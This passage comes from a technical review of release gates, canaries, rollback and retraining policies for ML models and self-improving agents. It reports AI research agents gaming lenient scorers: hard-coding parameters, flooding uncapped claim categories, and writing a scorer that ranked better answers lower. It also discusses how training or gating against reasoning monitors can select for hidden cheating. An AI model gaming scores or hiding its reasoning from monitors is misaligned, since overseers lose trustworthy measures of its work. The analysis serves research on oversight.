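RAR retrains less often than scheduled retraining, so it compares better when each retraining is weighted as equal to more errors. On the forest data, RAR made about 19,700 fewer correct predictions than scheduled retraining, but its actions counted as 135.5 fewer retrainings, so it comes out ahead if one retraining counts as more than 19,700/135.5 ≈ 145 errors. It made 135,400 more correct predictions than a model that never retrained, but its actions counted as 79.5 retrainings, so it loses that lead if one retraining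 counts as more than about 1,700 errors. On four streams, RAR beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining when the weight was between two such limits.

| Stream | Original data | Cost of one retraining at which RAR beat all three, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary corruption, then sudden drift | Electricity | 41 to 1,013 |
| No change added | Forest | 146 to 1,706 |
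| Gradual drift added | Forest | 162 to 1,984 |
| Sudden drift added | Electricity | 237 to 961 |

Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether there was one depended on the run. The four streams with a range come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than they look. All the ranges lie far above the costs the study originally planned to test, which went up to 5. A company that loses $10 on each wrong prediction would be in the range for the unaltered forest data if each retraining, including its checks, cost between about $1,500 and $17,000. Sadeghian and colleagues have no production data to show whether real costs fall in these ranges.

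RAR did less well against the policy that compared the expected gain from retraining with its penalty. That policy beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as 1 or 10 errors. At 100 errors, RAR was ahead on five streams. At 1,000, RAR was again ahead on five and clearly behind on seven, and some of its largest wins came because the other policy had almost stopped retraining.

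### What the canary cost

Sadeghian and colleagues also ran RAR without its canary, so that every challenger replaced the champion immediately and rollback was impossible. With ρ at 1, net utility rose on 11 of the 13 streams, by between about 1 and 10 correct predictions per 100 cases. It fell slightly on one stream and stayed the same on the poker data, where the data did not drift and RAR never retrained. Adding a canary to alarm-triggered retraining lowered net utility on 11 streams and raised it on one.

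The canary rejected many challengers that would have been improvements. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 61 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it. The canary also kept the old champion in service while each challenger waited for labels. On the short weather stream, RAR spent 46% of the time in canary stages, and the two challengers it promoted were exactly as accurate as the original model.

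A safeguard can be worth having even if it lowers the average result, as insurance is. But net utility counts every error equally, so it does not measure whether the canary prevented a few very costly ones. Blocking a $5 purchase and approving a $5,000 fraud would each count as one error. The conditions also favoured quick replacement, because retraining took few resources and the next model could soon replace a poor one. A company that releases a model every three months would have to keep using a poor one for longer.

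Sadeghian and colleagues planned to test whether the canary stops bad releases by scoring each challenger and the champion on the 5,000 cases after the challenger's creation. They cancelled this test because 167 of the 5,850 challengers had fewer than 5,000 cases left, and the plan had no rule for them. The study therefore measures the canary's downside over a whole run, but not how much harm it prevents per bad release.

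### When the inputs are wrong

The test of subtle corruption changed the units of some flight records and deleted some values, with changes kept small enough to pass the input checks. The checks caught only 0.5% of the altered records, which left the canary to catch any bad challengers. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one challenger for poor performance after the corruption began. Yet RAR beat only the policies that never retrain. Net of costs, it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than alarm-triggered retraining and about 23,400 fewer than scheduled retraining.

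Most of that loss probably has little to do with corruption, because RAR also trailed alarm-triggered retraining by about 28,700 on the original flight data. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute part of RAR's poor results on corrupted flight data to smaller training sets. RAR trained on roughly 1,900 to 2,300 labelled cases, compared with 2,700 for the policies without its conditions. The decision tree also performed poorly with thousands of different flight numbers. On a version with more obvious corruption, RAR trailed alarm-triggered retraining by 22,800, and switching to a simpler type of model changed the score by nearly as much, about 21,600.

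The corruption in this test also never ended. If a feed switches permanently from miles to kilometres, a model trained on kilometres may be the right one to use, even if the switch was unintended. Rollback should be more useful against a temporary fault, because a model trained during the fault will be wrong once it is over. In the only main stream with temporary corruption, RAR made about 200 more correct predictions out of 45,000 than alarm-triggered retraining, but about 400 fewer than scheduled retraining.

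The different waiting periods helped in a stream built to test them, which had 2,266 corrupted cases, 500 clean ones and then a real change. In all 30 runs, the system with a single wait of 5,000 cases after any rollback was still blocked from retraining when the change came. RAR ended its wait 146 cases before the change and was 4.5 points more accurate over the whole stream. But Sadeghian and colleagues designed this stream after an earlier one had shown no benefit, and if the change had come 200 cases sooner, neither system would have been allowed to retrain when it arrived.

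### The worst outcomes

If the canary works as insurance, it should at least improve the worst results. The study planned to measure this in three ways: the lowest net utility in any run, the largest fall in accuracy over a moving window of 500 cases, and the time spent doing worse than the trivial baseline.

The lowest scores followed the averages closely. On the forest data, RAR's worst run scored about 363,000, against 401,000 for alarm-triggered retraining. RAR's largest fall in accuracy was smaller than that of alarm-triggered retraining on five streams, larger on six and the same on two. The size of the fall depended much more on the stream than on the policy, ranging from 17 points on the poker data to about 90 or more on the forest data. Time below the trivial baseline is available only for the tests of waiting periods. On the specially built stream, RAR was below the baseline for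 about 13,300 cases and the version with a single wait for about 16,400.

In the stream with temporary corruption, RAR's accuracy barely varied between runs and was more consistent than the accuracy with a canary alone. On the unaltered electricity data, RAR's accuracy varied over three times as much as with a canary alone, because a few borderline promotions determined which model served thousands of later cases.

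These results give no general reason to expect a canary to prevent the worst outcomes. They also don't rule it out for releases much worse than any in the study, since the canary was simulated and the models were small. A company would have to test its own settings in any case, because the effect of a change depended on the data. Sending the challenger 10% of cases instead of 20% produced about 12,400 more correct predictions on the obviously corrupted flight data but about 2,900 fewer on the stream with temporary corruption. Of 21 changes to RAR's settings, ten helped one group of streams and hurt another.

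### Handing cases to people

RAR keeps using the champion while it waits for evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that can stop making decisions. It labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the model's error rate that stays valid under repeated checking. If this limit exceeds a target, such as 20%, the system hands cases to people and schedules a rollback, or a retraining if it has rolled back too recently. If the limit is below the target, it makes adjustments that use fewer resources. Unlike RAR, which can roll back only during a canary, Drift2Act can withdraw a model that has been in full service for months.

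The paper assigns a cost of 12 units to a retraining, 1.5 to a rollback, 0.3 to handing over cases and 0.05 to each label. These are its results on tissue images from several hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late.

| Policy | Total cost | Steps above the target error rate | Steps to recover after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
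| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The last two columns contradict each other. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate returns to the target, so a recovery time of 62 should mean at least 62 steps above the target, not zero. The costs are also hard to explain. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, the paper's formula needs about 880 labels to show that the true rate is below 20%, even at the first step, when the formula is least strict. Those labels would cost 44 units, more than Drift2Act's total on any of the paper's three streams. Handing over decisions when the error rate is uncertain is a sensible precaution, but these figures are not good evidence of how well it works.

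### When retraining is worth its price

Cash App's method uses the same ratio as RAR, the cost of a retraining divided by the cost of an error. Its tests cover ten values of this ratio, from free retraining to retraining so expensive that it is never worthwhile. A company may instead have a fixed budget. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for this case that keeps a running total. Each update adds its cost to the total, each time step subtracts a fixed allowance, and the system updates the model only if the expected gain is large enough for the current total.

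Suppose an update uses 1 unit of resources and the allowance is 0.1 per step. With no debt, the rule requires a weighted gain of 0.4. An update leaves a debt of 0.9 and raises the requirement to 1.3, which then falls back to 0.4 over nine steps. The system can therefore respond to a sudden drop in accuracy while staying within its allowance in the long run. Piaseczny and colleagues report that the rule beat four others on four datasets. However, it has no canary or rollback, and it requires measuring the model's current loss at every step.

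Retraining on a simple schedule can also work better than waiting for signs of trouble. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations that limited each policy to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
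| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when the ADWIN detector raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to random variation. When retraining was quick and the change was sudden, it used up its retraining budget before the change. ADWIN had the opposite problem and missed many gradual changes. The schedule had an advantage here because Dasari spread its retrainings over a stream of known length with the change in the middle, so about half of them always remained when the change came. The schedule did worse under repeated switching, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

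A slow pipeline can also make a system skip scheduled retrainings. In the simulations, a new retraining could not start until the previous model was in service. Retraining was due every 500 cases, but training and deploying each model took 520, so every second retraining was skipped and about 10 of the 20 budgeted ones ran. RAR also handles one challenger at a time, and its cycle takes 6,390 cases, so it would restrict a schedule far more.

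In Dasari's simulations, the choice of policy no longer made a meaningful difference in any of 54 comparisons when the model learned a little from every case as it arrived. Never retraining did as well as any schedule. This was a simple linear model that received every label immediately, which a fraud model does not. A champion-challenger process also depends on testing a finished challenger before it reaches customers, and continuous learning leaves none to test because the live model changes with every case. Corrupted data alters the model as soon as its labels arrive.

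## Held-out gates on systems that improve themselves

The simulated pipelines in the last section trained new models because the world had changed. A self-improving system produces challengers whether or not anything has changed, and it uses its own earlier results to decide what to try next. Each round therefore gives it another chance to get better at the test without getting better at the task. This problem appeared early, in its mildest form, in game-playing programs.

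### Go, where the score is the goal

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, had a champion-challenger gate. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that the champion network played the games on which the next network trained. Each new network then played 400 games against the champion and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. If the two networks were equally good, the challenger's number of wins would have a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass about 2% of the time. A challenger with a true win rate of 55% would pass about half the time.

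Its successor, AlphaZero, had no gate. A single network learned continuously, and its latest version always played the training games. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. This shows that a system can improve itself to a very high level without a gate, but it doesn't measure the gate's effect, because the two programs differed in other ways, including computing power.

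Gating a self-improving system is unusually easy in Go. Developers want the network to win under the real rules, so there is no flawed grader to exploit, and they can generate unlimited test games. A network that gets worse also starts losing, and those losses become its next training data. A company improving a chatbot, however, has an imperfect measure of quality and a limited number of test cases.

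### When the score is only a stand-in

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers automatically. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system is optimised too far against such a score. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

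One of their two methods involves no training. The language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the best. The reference score then follows a simple curve:

reference gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because *d*² grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the decline is slow. If the gain peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, it would not return to zero until choosing the best of about five million. Reinforcement learning, the other method, changes the model itself and can move it much further. Larger reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, delayed the decline.

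A champion-challenger gate that used the small reward model would not have helped. Each new version beat the previous one on that model's score, so the gate would have kept promoting versions after the reference score had started to fall. A gate that used the reference score would have stopped near its peak. The reference score also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

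### A robot agent with and without a gate

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, ran the same self-improving system with and without a gate. In this system, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol controls a simulated robot arm by looking at screenshots of a 3D scene and moving a virtual gripper. The model never changes, but the system improves its harness (the prompts, tools and control rules around the model). In each round, a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reads full records of the latest trials and makes one change to the harness. The system then attempts the same cases with the new harness, and each trial ends in success or failure.

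Without a gate, the system kept every change and built the next one on it. With 100 trials per round, training success rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, fell to 34% by the eighth and was 38% after the tenth. With smaller batches, training success fell further over 20 rounds, from 40% to 15% with 20 trials per round, from 30% to 10% with ten, and from 40% to zero with five.

With the gate, a challenger replaced the champion only if it succeeded in more of the same cases than the champion did. After 30 rounds, Wei and colleagues tested each final champion on ten new tasks, with ten starting positions per task. The original harness succeeded in 51 of these 100 trials.

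| Trials per round | Training success, first to final champion | Promotions in 30 rounds | Held-out success of final champion | Held-out average of five harnesses (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 47% | 44.6% (35–49%) |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 3 | 54% | 51.4% (48–54%) |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 2 | 51% | 52.8% (50–55%) |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 8 | 67% | 61.0% (51–67%) |

Held-out success rose from 51% to 67% with 100 trials per round. With ten trials per round, the champion reached 70% on its training cases, the highest figure in the table, but only 54% on the held-out tasks.

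The new tasks were an audit set, because the system never received their results. Promotion depended only on the training cases, which the optimising model also read in full. The experiment therefore tests whether a gate helps when it uses the same cases as the training loop, not held-out ones. The results suggest that it can if there are enough cases.

### How much of the robot result could be luck

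A score of 67 out of 100 has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 76%. The original harness's interval is 41% to 61%. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 16-point gain would have a standard error of 6.9 points and an interval from about 3 to 29. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time.

Both harnesses faced the same cases, so a paired test might give a narrower interval, but the paper reports only totals. Accounting for grouping by task could widen the interval, because the 100 trials cover only ten tasks and a harness that improves on one starting position will probably improve on the others for that task. If the gains within a task had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval would run from about −6 to 38 points. None of the three smaller batches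 produced a champion that differs reliably from the original harness.

These intervals cover only random variation in the test trials. Wei and colleagues ran one gated campaign at each batch size, and a second campaign might have produced different changes. The five harnesses in the last column don't show how much results vary between campaigns, because they come from the same campaign and share most of their changes.

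The training scores contain more luck. The champion keeps the score that won it promotion, so later challengers have to beat its luckiest result. If all 30 challengers were only as good as the original, about three would still set a new record, or fewer when ties are common. The campaigns with smaller batches had one, three and two promotions, which is roughly what luck would give, but the largest campaign had eight, more than luck would usually produce. The best of 31 equally good harnesses would score about two standard deviations above average, which is up to 30 points with ten trials per round and up to 10 points with 100. Luck could therefore explain most of the 40-point rise in the ten-trial campaign and perhaps half of the 19-point rise in the largest one.

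The evidence that the system gets worse without a gate is weaker than it looks. A fall from 42 successes to 34 is 1.2 standard errors. Wei and colleagues also stopped the ungated runs once they saw a clear downward trend, which tends to exaggerate the decline, and they give no held-out scores for those runs. Still, performance fell at all four batch sizes, so a real decline is plausible.

The experiment also can't show why large batches work. A batch of 100 makes the gate more precise, but it also gives the optimising model more failures to learn from. And because the campaigns had equal numbers of rounds, those with batches of 100 used ten times as many trials as those with batches of ten.

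### Five other systems

Other 2026 projects built different gates. Most are described in papers by one author or a small team, with little repetition of experiments. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that repairs an assistant that answers questions about long chat histories. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that work on open research problems and can propose changes to their own instructions. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CHASE, which improves an agent's harness while altering the format of its test. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) tests written advice for a coding assistant before keeping it. In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), AI research agents develop a program that plays Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game.

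| Study | What the gate tests | What the system learns | What the gate rejected | Whether gains carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | More successes on the training cases | Full training records and reasons for recent rejections | 22 of 30 challengers in the largest campaign | Up 16 points on new tasks |
| Nakajima | No loss on 100 held-out questions, after a test on 50 others | Its failures on the 50, and which changes passed | 30 of 44 changes, two of them on held-out questions | Unknown, with no further test set |
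| Ganesan | Little or no loss on two sets of tasks, and limited extra cost | Records of earlier runs, but no hidden scores | The only change it wrote for itself | No promoted change to test |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether gains survive a change of format | Training records and the formats that exposed earlier harnesses | Every candidate in the first two rounds of one experiment | Most of the gain survived on software tasks |
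| Giampieri | Better results with the advice than without it | The developer's corrections and reasons for rejections | 14 of 25 bad suggestions planted as a check, with no verdict on the other 11, none of which it kept | Up 55 points on new tasks, but much less with a stronger model |
| Ma and Wang | Better results in simulated games with new random numbers | Simulation results and records of live games | Some candidates, with no count given | One version's live rating fell, and later ones rose |

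### A held-out gate that rejected two changes

Regimes has the most conventional held-out gate of the group. It drafts a change after studying the assistant's failures on 50 questions. The change must first reduce the main kind of failure on those 50 without lowering overall accuracy there, and then must not lower accuracy on 100 held-out questions. In five runs, the system drafted 44 changes. One failed a check of its code and 27 failed on the 50 questions. The other 16 reached the held-out gate, and 14 passed. The test on the 50 questions therefore made nearly all the rejections, although the paper's abstract credits the held-out gate with rejecting many overfitted changes.

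In five runs, the final assistants were 8, 6, 5, 10 and 1 points more accurate on the held-out questions than the originals. Only one of these gains remains statistically significant after correcting for five tests. All five runs drew their questions from the same pool of 500, and Nakajima estimates that random variation in the model's answers accounts for 2 to 4 points.

The weakest run shows the problem with a gate that requires no margin of improvement. A change that leaves held-out accuracy unchanged will pass, and a useless change that alters ten answers at random has a 62% chance of fixing at least as many as it breaks. In this run, five successive changes to the assistant's prompt passed with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, but the final assistant was one point better than the original. The later changes mostly altered answers to questions that earlier ones had already fixed.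 Nakajima proposes a stricter margin and a rule that stops the loop when gains level off.

Every promotion within a run also depended on the same 100 questions. That run used them seven times, and the reuse formula given earlier would require about 1,570 questions for that many uses, at five-point precision and a 5% risk of error. Without an audit set, there is no way to tell how much of any gain would hold on new questions.

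### Exploits that work on unseen cases

Held-out questions can't expose a trick that works on the whole test. In the US Treasury documents that OfficeQA asks questions about, 95% of the statements of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", appear immediately above a table. An agent can therefore find the units by looking just above the table, which works equally well on held-out questions. The trick stops working if the documents are laid out differently.

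CHASE searches for such changes of layout. One agent improves the harness, and another rearranges the format of the test to remove as much of the improvement as it can. It may not change the questions, the answers or the evidence, and software checks that it hasn't. Zhu and colleagues measure the damage as:

lost gain = gain in the original format − gain in the new format

Both gains are measured against the original harness, since a new layout might make the task harder for every agent. If the loss recurs on fresh questions, the new format joins a permanent collection. No later harness may lose more than a set amount (five points on OfficeQA) in any format in the collection.

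On OfficeQA, the first new harness was 8.2 points better than the original in the usual format and 5.1 points worse in the rearranged one. The second round produced nothing that met the limit either, so the system went back to the original harness. In the third round, it found a change that gained 4.1 points and passed. On 76 questions the system had never used, the final harness scored 68.9% and the original 68.0%, with an uncertainty of about nine points either way. The gate prevented a bad promotion, but the system improved little.

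An artificial test with known shortcuts gives a clearer result. HarnessEvolve, a rival system whose gates include held-out tasks, raised accuracy from 81.9% to 93.6%. After Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts, its advantage over the original harness shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0. CHASE gained 5.3 points with the shortcuts in place and 23.1 without them. On 21 software-repair tasks, a change of format cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. That comparison favours CHASE, because the new format came from CHASE's own collection and its designers chose the final harness partly for its ability to withstand that format, which HarnessEvolve had not been exposed to.

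Ganesan's research agents try to improve on the best known answer to a problem. They see only a public score, while a hidden score decides what counts. Agents exploited a lenient scoring program four times, usually within one round. One task was to build a neural network that could add ten-digit numbers with as few adjustable parameters as possible. An agent claimed to need only one parameter after rewriting four others as fixed numbers in the code. In a search for planets, an agent noted that two categories of claim had no limit on credit and submitted 279 signals in them.

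Ganesan credits the hidden scores and deliberate attempts to fool each scoring program with keeping the final results trustworthy. But on problems that a program can check exactly, the same program produces both the hidden and public scores, so hiding one can't reveal a flaw in the program. In one later run, an agent wrote a scoring program that gave better answers lower scores. Ganesan's automatic checks missed this because they tested whether the program accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked answers correctly.

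### What a rejection proves

A gate's rejections are informative only if it also passes good changes, because a gate that rejected everything would never promote a bad one. Giampieri planted suggestions of known quality to test Cortex, a tool that decides which suggestions a coding assistant should keep. Cortex has the assistant attempt saved tasks several times with a new suggestion and several times without it. It keeps the suggestion if results improve overall, the assistant used it, and no task gets noticeably worse. Cortex kept none of the 20 useless or five harmful suggestions, but only two of the four good ones.

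The perfect record on bad advice is weaker evidence than it sounds, as Giampieri acknowledges. The assistant never opened the 20 useless suggestions or two of the harmful ones, so they could not affect its work. It read the other three harmful ones, but mainly on tasks it was already failing, where advice could do little further damage. Cortex reached no verdict on those three, even when one broke a task the assistant had been passing. To test whether a gate detects harm, a developer has to include tasks that the champion passes.

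The gate rejected the Infinity Machine's one self-written change because it cost too much to run. After reviewing 16 runs, the system had added four pieces of advice to its own instructions, such as not repeating searches that earlier agents had tried. The new version scored 0.944 on the tasks it could learn from, up from 0.927. Both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so the gate could have detected a loss there but not an improvement. The new version cost 2.02 times as much to run as the old one, and the gate's limit was 1.5 times. All the research results in the paper came from instructions that the system had not modified, and Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that it improves itself.

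The same gate sends any change that gains more than 0.3 to a person instead of promoting it. Other systems could copy this rule, since such a large jump may well mean that the system has found a flaw in the scoring.

### A better score with a different model or in a live game

Cortex produced the largest gain on new tasks. Giampieri ran it four times from scratch on a small software project with conventions that the assistant, Claude Haiku 4.5, often broke. The assistant's success rate rose by 55 points on held-out tasks, with a 95% interval from 34 to 74. The rate hardly changed on ordinary bugs, which involved no conventions to learn. Giampieri measured one set of advice twice and got results 3.3 points apart, which gives a sense of the random variation.

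The advice helped a stronger model much less. One run's advice raised Haiku's success rate by 66.7 points but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, with an interval from −2.8 to 13.9, because Sonnet already followed most of the conventions. Wei and colleagues found that a harness for kitchen tasks helped the stronger model more. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 2 successes in 100 to 37, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra from 37 to 83, though the same cases had guided the changes to the harness. A promotion therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested. A company that switches to a new model should run the gate again, and some old instructions may now only add cost.

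The Hearthstone program had the most demanding test, because it also played real opponents. Its developers added a second check after the best of many saved versions seemed to finish first 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points more often than before, but did 0.7 points worse when tested with new random numbers. From then on, a version had to do well in simulated games that had not been used to choose it.

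The tenth version passed easily, finishing first in 24.2% of simulated games compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. On the live ladder, its rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The software that connects the program to the game failed in 18 of those games, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how well the program played. In 47 games without such failures, versions 8 to 10 finished in an average position of 3.57 out of eight, about the same as the second version's 3.46. The large improvement in simulation did not clearly carry over to live games, although a higher rating also brings stronger opponents. Ma and Wang found that the simulated test had hidden a weakness in the early and middle parts of the game.

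The program's earlier new games had used new random numbers, but the same simulator and opponents built in the same way. Live play also tested the simulator, and it led to 184 corrections, including 14 adjustments to the simulated opponents. Testing resumed after the developers fixed the connection and retrained the program, and its rating passed 14,000 by the end of the 392 recorded games. The 32 bad games served as a canary release, and the only loss was rating points. A medical or financial model would need a safer test for errors in its simulator.

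### Keeping a monitor out of training

Some developers also check a model by having a monitor read the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against such a monitor made the monitor less informative, and in September 2026 its practice was to hide reasoning from automated graders. This prevents graders from rewarding a model for making its reasoning look innocent, so the reasoning remains useful to a monitor that isn't used in training.

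A release gate can undo this protection if it rejects challengers that the monitor flags and the system builds its next round from those that pass. If cheating raises scores, the share of challengers that cheat without revealing it can then grow each round, as with the repeated selection described earlier. The developers would do better to investigate why a challenger cheated and correct the scoring program so that cheating no longer raises scores.

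Ganesan's experience shows how much the developers could lose. In two of the four cases of gaming, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or reports before he found it in the scores. He calls reading those notebooks a cheap way to detect gaming. It worked in a system that scored agents on their solutions and did not penalise them for admitting exploits.

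## Records and interviews from production systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from recorded data and simulators, where a bad release harms nobody. Companies with champion-challenger pipelines know which of their releases failed and what the failures cost, but they rarely publish either and are more willing to describe their safeguards.

### How Uber releases a model

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards the company introduced in the first half of 2025. Uber's machine-learning platform, Michelangelo, has over 400 active uses and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. It runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month and retrains many models daily or weekly.

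Software first checks the data for values of the wrong type, changed distributions and unexpected numbers of distinct values. Engineers must mark missing values as missing instead of replacing them with a placeholder, and must fill gaps the same way in training and live use. Each training run records the average, percentiles and share of missing values for every numeric feature, which later monitoring uses as a reference. It also produces a standard report on the model's accuracy and most influential features.

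Every model then has to make predictions on past production data. Most of the important online models also go through a shadow test. A team can set up its own, with its own measures and rules for passing, or use an automatic version that mainly checks whether the predictions have shifted. The automatic version takes less work but is a weak test of quality, since a good challenger's predictions should differ from those of a stale champion.

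A challenger that passes its tests gets a small share of traffic. Software restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold. Uber also monitors prediction quality during this stage, but names only those three measures as triggers for automatic rollback. These measures change quickly when a server crashes or is overloaded, but a fraud model that promptly returns wrong scores might not affect any of them.

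After full release, a monitoring system called Hue tracks score distributions, missing inputs, drift, and whether live features match stored ones. In high-risk cases, it can block a promotion until someone fixes the problem.

Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes a system whose main check before deployment was whether a model could load and make a prediction on sample data. Several models shared each server process, so one faulty model could interrupt the others. The paper lists near real-time accuracy monitoring and a better fallback as future work.

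Two features of the 2021 system could have weakened the safeguards. First, it retired models that had gone unused for longer than a period their owners set. An old champion gets no traffic once a challenger has replaced it, so if that period was short, the system could retire the version needed for a rollback. Second, the system could pause shadow tests when servers were under pressure, leaving no comparison between the models for the busiest hours.

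### What Uber's safety score measures

Uber combines four figures into a safety score for each family of models.

| Part of the score | What Uber counts | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Production models evaluated in the last 30 days | Whether they did well |
| Shadow tests | Releases tested on live traffic | Whether anyone acted on the differences |
| Unit tests | Code covered by tests, overall and in new lines | Whether the data were right |
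| Performance monitoring | Models with active monitoring and alerts | How many alerts were false, or came too late |

Teams that run their own live experiments get full credit for shadow testing. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* describes a separate system that covers the quality of the models themselves, including accuracy and drift.

By mid-2025, more than 75% of Uber's critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" safety level, though Uber doesn't explain what that level requires. More than 75% of critical online uses included shadow tests, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of the year. The safeguards spread quickly, which is evidence that a large company can apply them to hundreds of uses.

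Uber reports that it now detects within hours problems that once lasted for days, and that its systems have stopped small faults from becoming large incidents. It doesn't publish how many challengers failed, how many releases it rolled back, how many rollbacks were mistakes, or how many bad models got through. In an earlier account of automatic releases for app features, Uber reports thousands of releases and a doubling of speed, but not how many faults the system caught. Without such counts, these accounts are not evidence that the safeguards prevent bad releases.

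Even a count of rollbacks would not be enough to judge whether the safeguards work. Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases, of which 20 are bad, and withdraws 60. If those 60 include 18 of the bad releases, the safeguards caught 90% of the bad releases but also withdrew 42 good models. If they include only one, the company would have done as well by withdrawing 60 releases at random. Telling these cases apart requires finding out later whether each withdrawn model was really worse, and few companies have a reason to spend money on that.

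### Two companies with fraud to catch

DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, uses shadow tests, which Nugman (2022) calls "dark shipping" and presents as a way to release fraud models quickly without giving up reliability. Each of the company's models uses dozens or hundreds of features, and a shadow test can reveal whether any of them behave differently in live use.

The payment app Cash App has focused on the decision to retrain. Its customers change their behaviour, and people trying to cheat it change theirs on purpose, so it considers the problem especially serious for risk models. The 2025 paper behind Cash App's forecasting method describes the decision as hard because a company usually has only a few recent labelled examples, doesn't know how large or harmful the change is, and has to decide how many errors one retraining is worth. Uber retrains many models on a fixed daily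 or weekly schedule. That may be reasonable if training costs little and outcomes arrive quickly, but a fraud team that waits a month for disputes has less to gain from training every night.

### Most models trained at Google never went into service

Records kept by software avoid some of the problems with companies' own accounts. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,000 pipelines at Google that trained about 450,000 models over four months. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams working on products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. Most trained about one model a day, but some trained close to a thousand, and the average was seven.

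About 80% of the models never went into service. (The paper's introduction puts releases at one in four, which fits its average of about three unreleased models between releases.) A model could go unused because a check rejected it, because the pipeline limited how often it released one, or because engineers were training several versions side by side as an experiment. Only about half the pipelines included the standard steps that check data or models and block a release if something is wrong. In the other half, those steps can't explain why models went unused, although some teams may have written their own checks.

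Xin and colleagues found no simple explanation for why some challengers were not released. If drift were the cause, the training data for unreleased models should have differed more from the previous run's, but the average similarity scores were close, at 0.109 for released models and 0.099 for unreleased ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Code changes did not explain it either, since the training code was the same as in the previous run for 84% of released models and 85% of unreleased ones.

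They also ruled out limits on release frequency, but less convincingly. Releases averaged about 40 hours apart and a training run took 168 hours, so they concluded that models were unlikely to be arriving faster than the limit allowed. But training runs can overlap. A pipeline that starts a week-long run every day will finish one every day, and if it may release only one model every two days, half of the models will go unused.

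Xin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which runs would lead to a release. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on released and unreleased models. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier reached 74% using only the data, the code history and the type of model. Adding counts of the processing and training steps raised this to 82%, and adding the steps after training, including validation, raised it to 95%. Validation and release are therefore closely linked, but this doesn't show how often a poor validation result stopped a release, because a run that crashed before validation would give the classifier much the same input as one whose model did poorly in validation.

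The practical proposal was to stop runs that the classifier predicted would not lead to a release. This could save half the computing spent on unreleased models without delaying any release in the test data. A company that adopted it would face the selective-labels problem again, because it could not check whether the classifier was right about the runs it stopped. It should therefore let a random sample of those runs continue.

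The sample included only pipelines that had released at least one model, so the share of all trained models that went unused was probably higher than in the sample. The records also didn't include how the released models performed, so we can't tell from them whether pipelines with validation steps had fewer bad releases. That comparison would be useful, and a company with thousands of pipelines could make it. Uber's 2025 figures don't provide a newer estimate of the share of models that went unused, because they include the number of training jobs but not the number of releases.

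### Outages with ordinary causes

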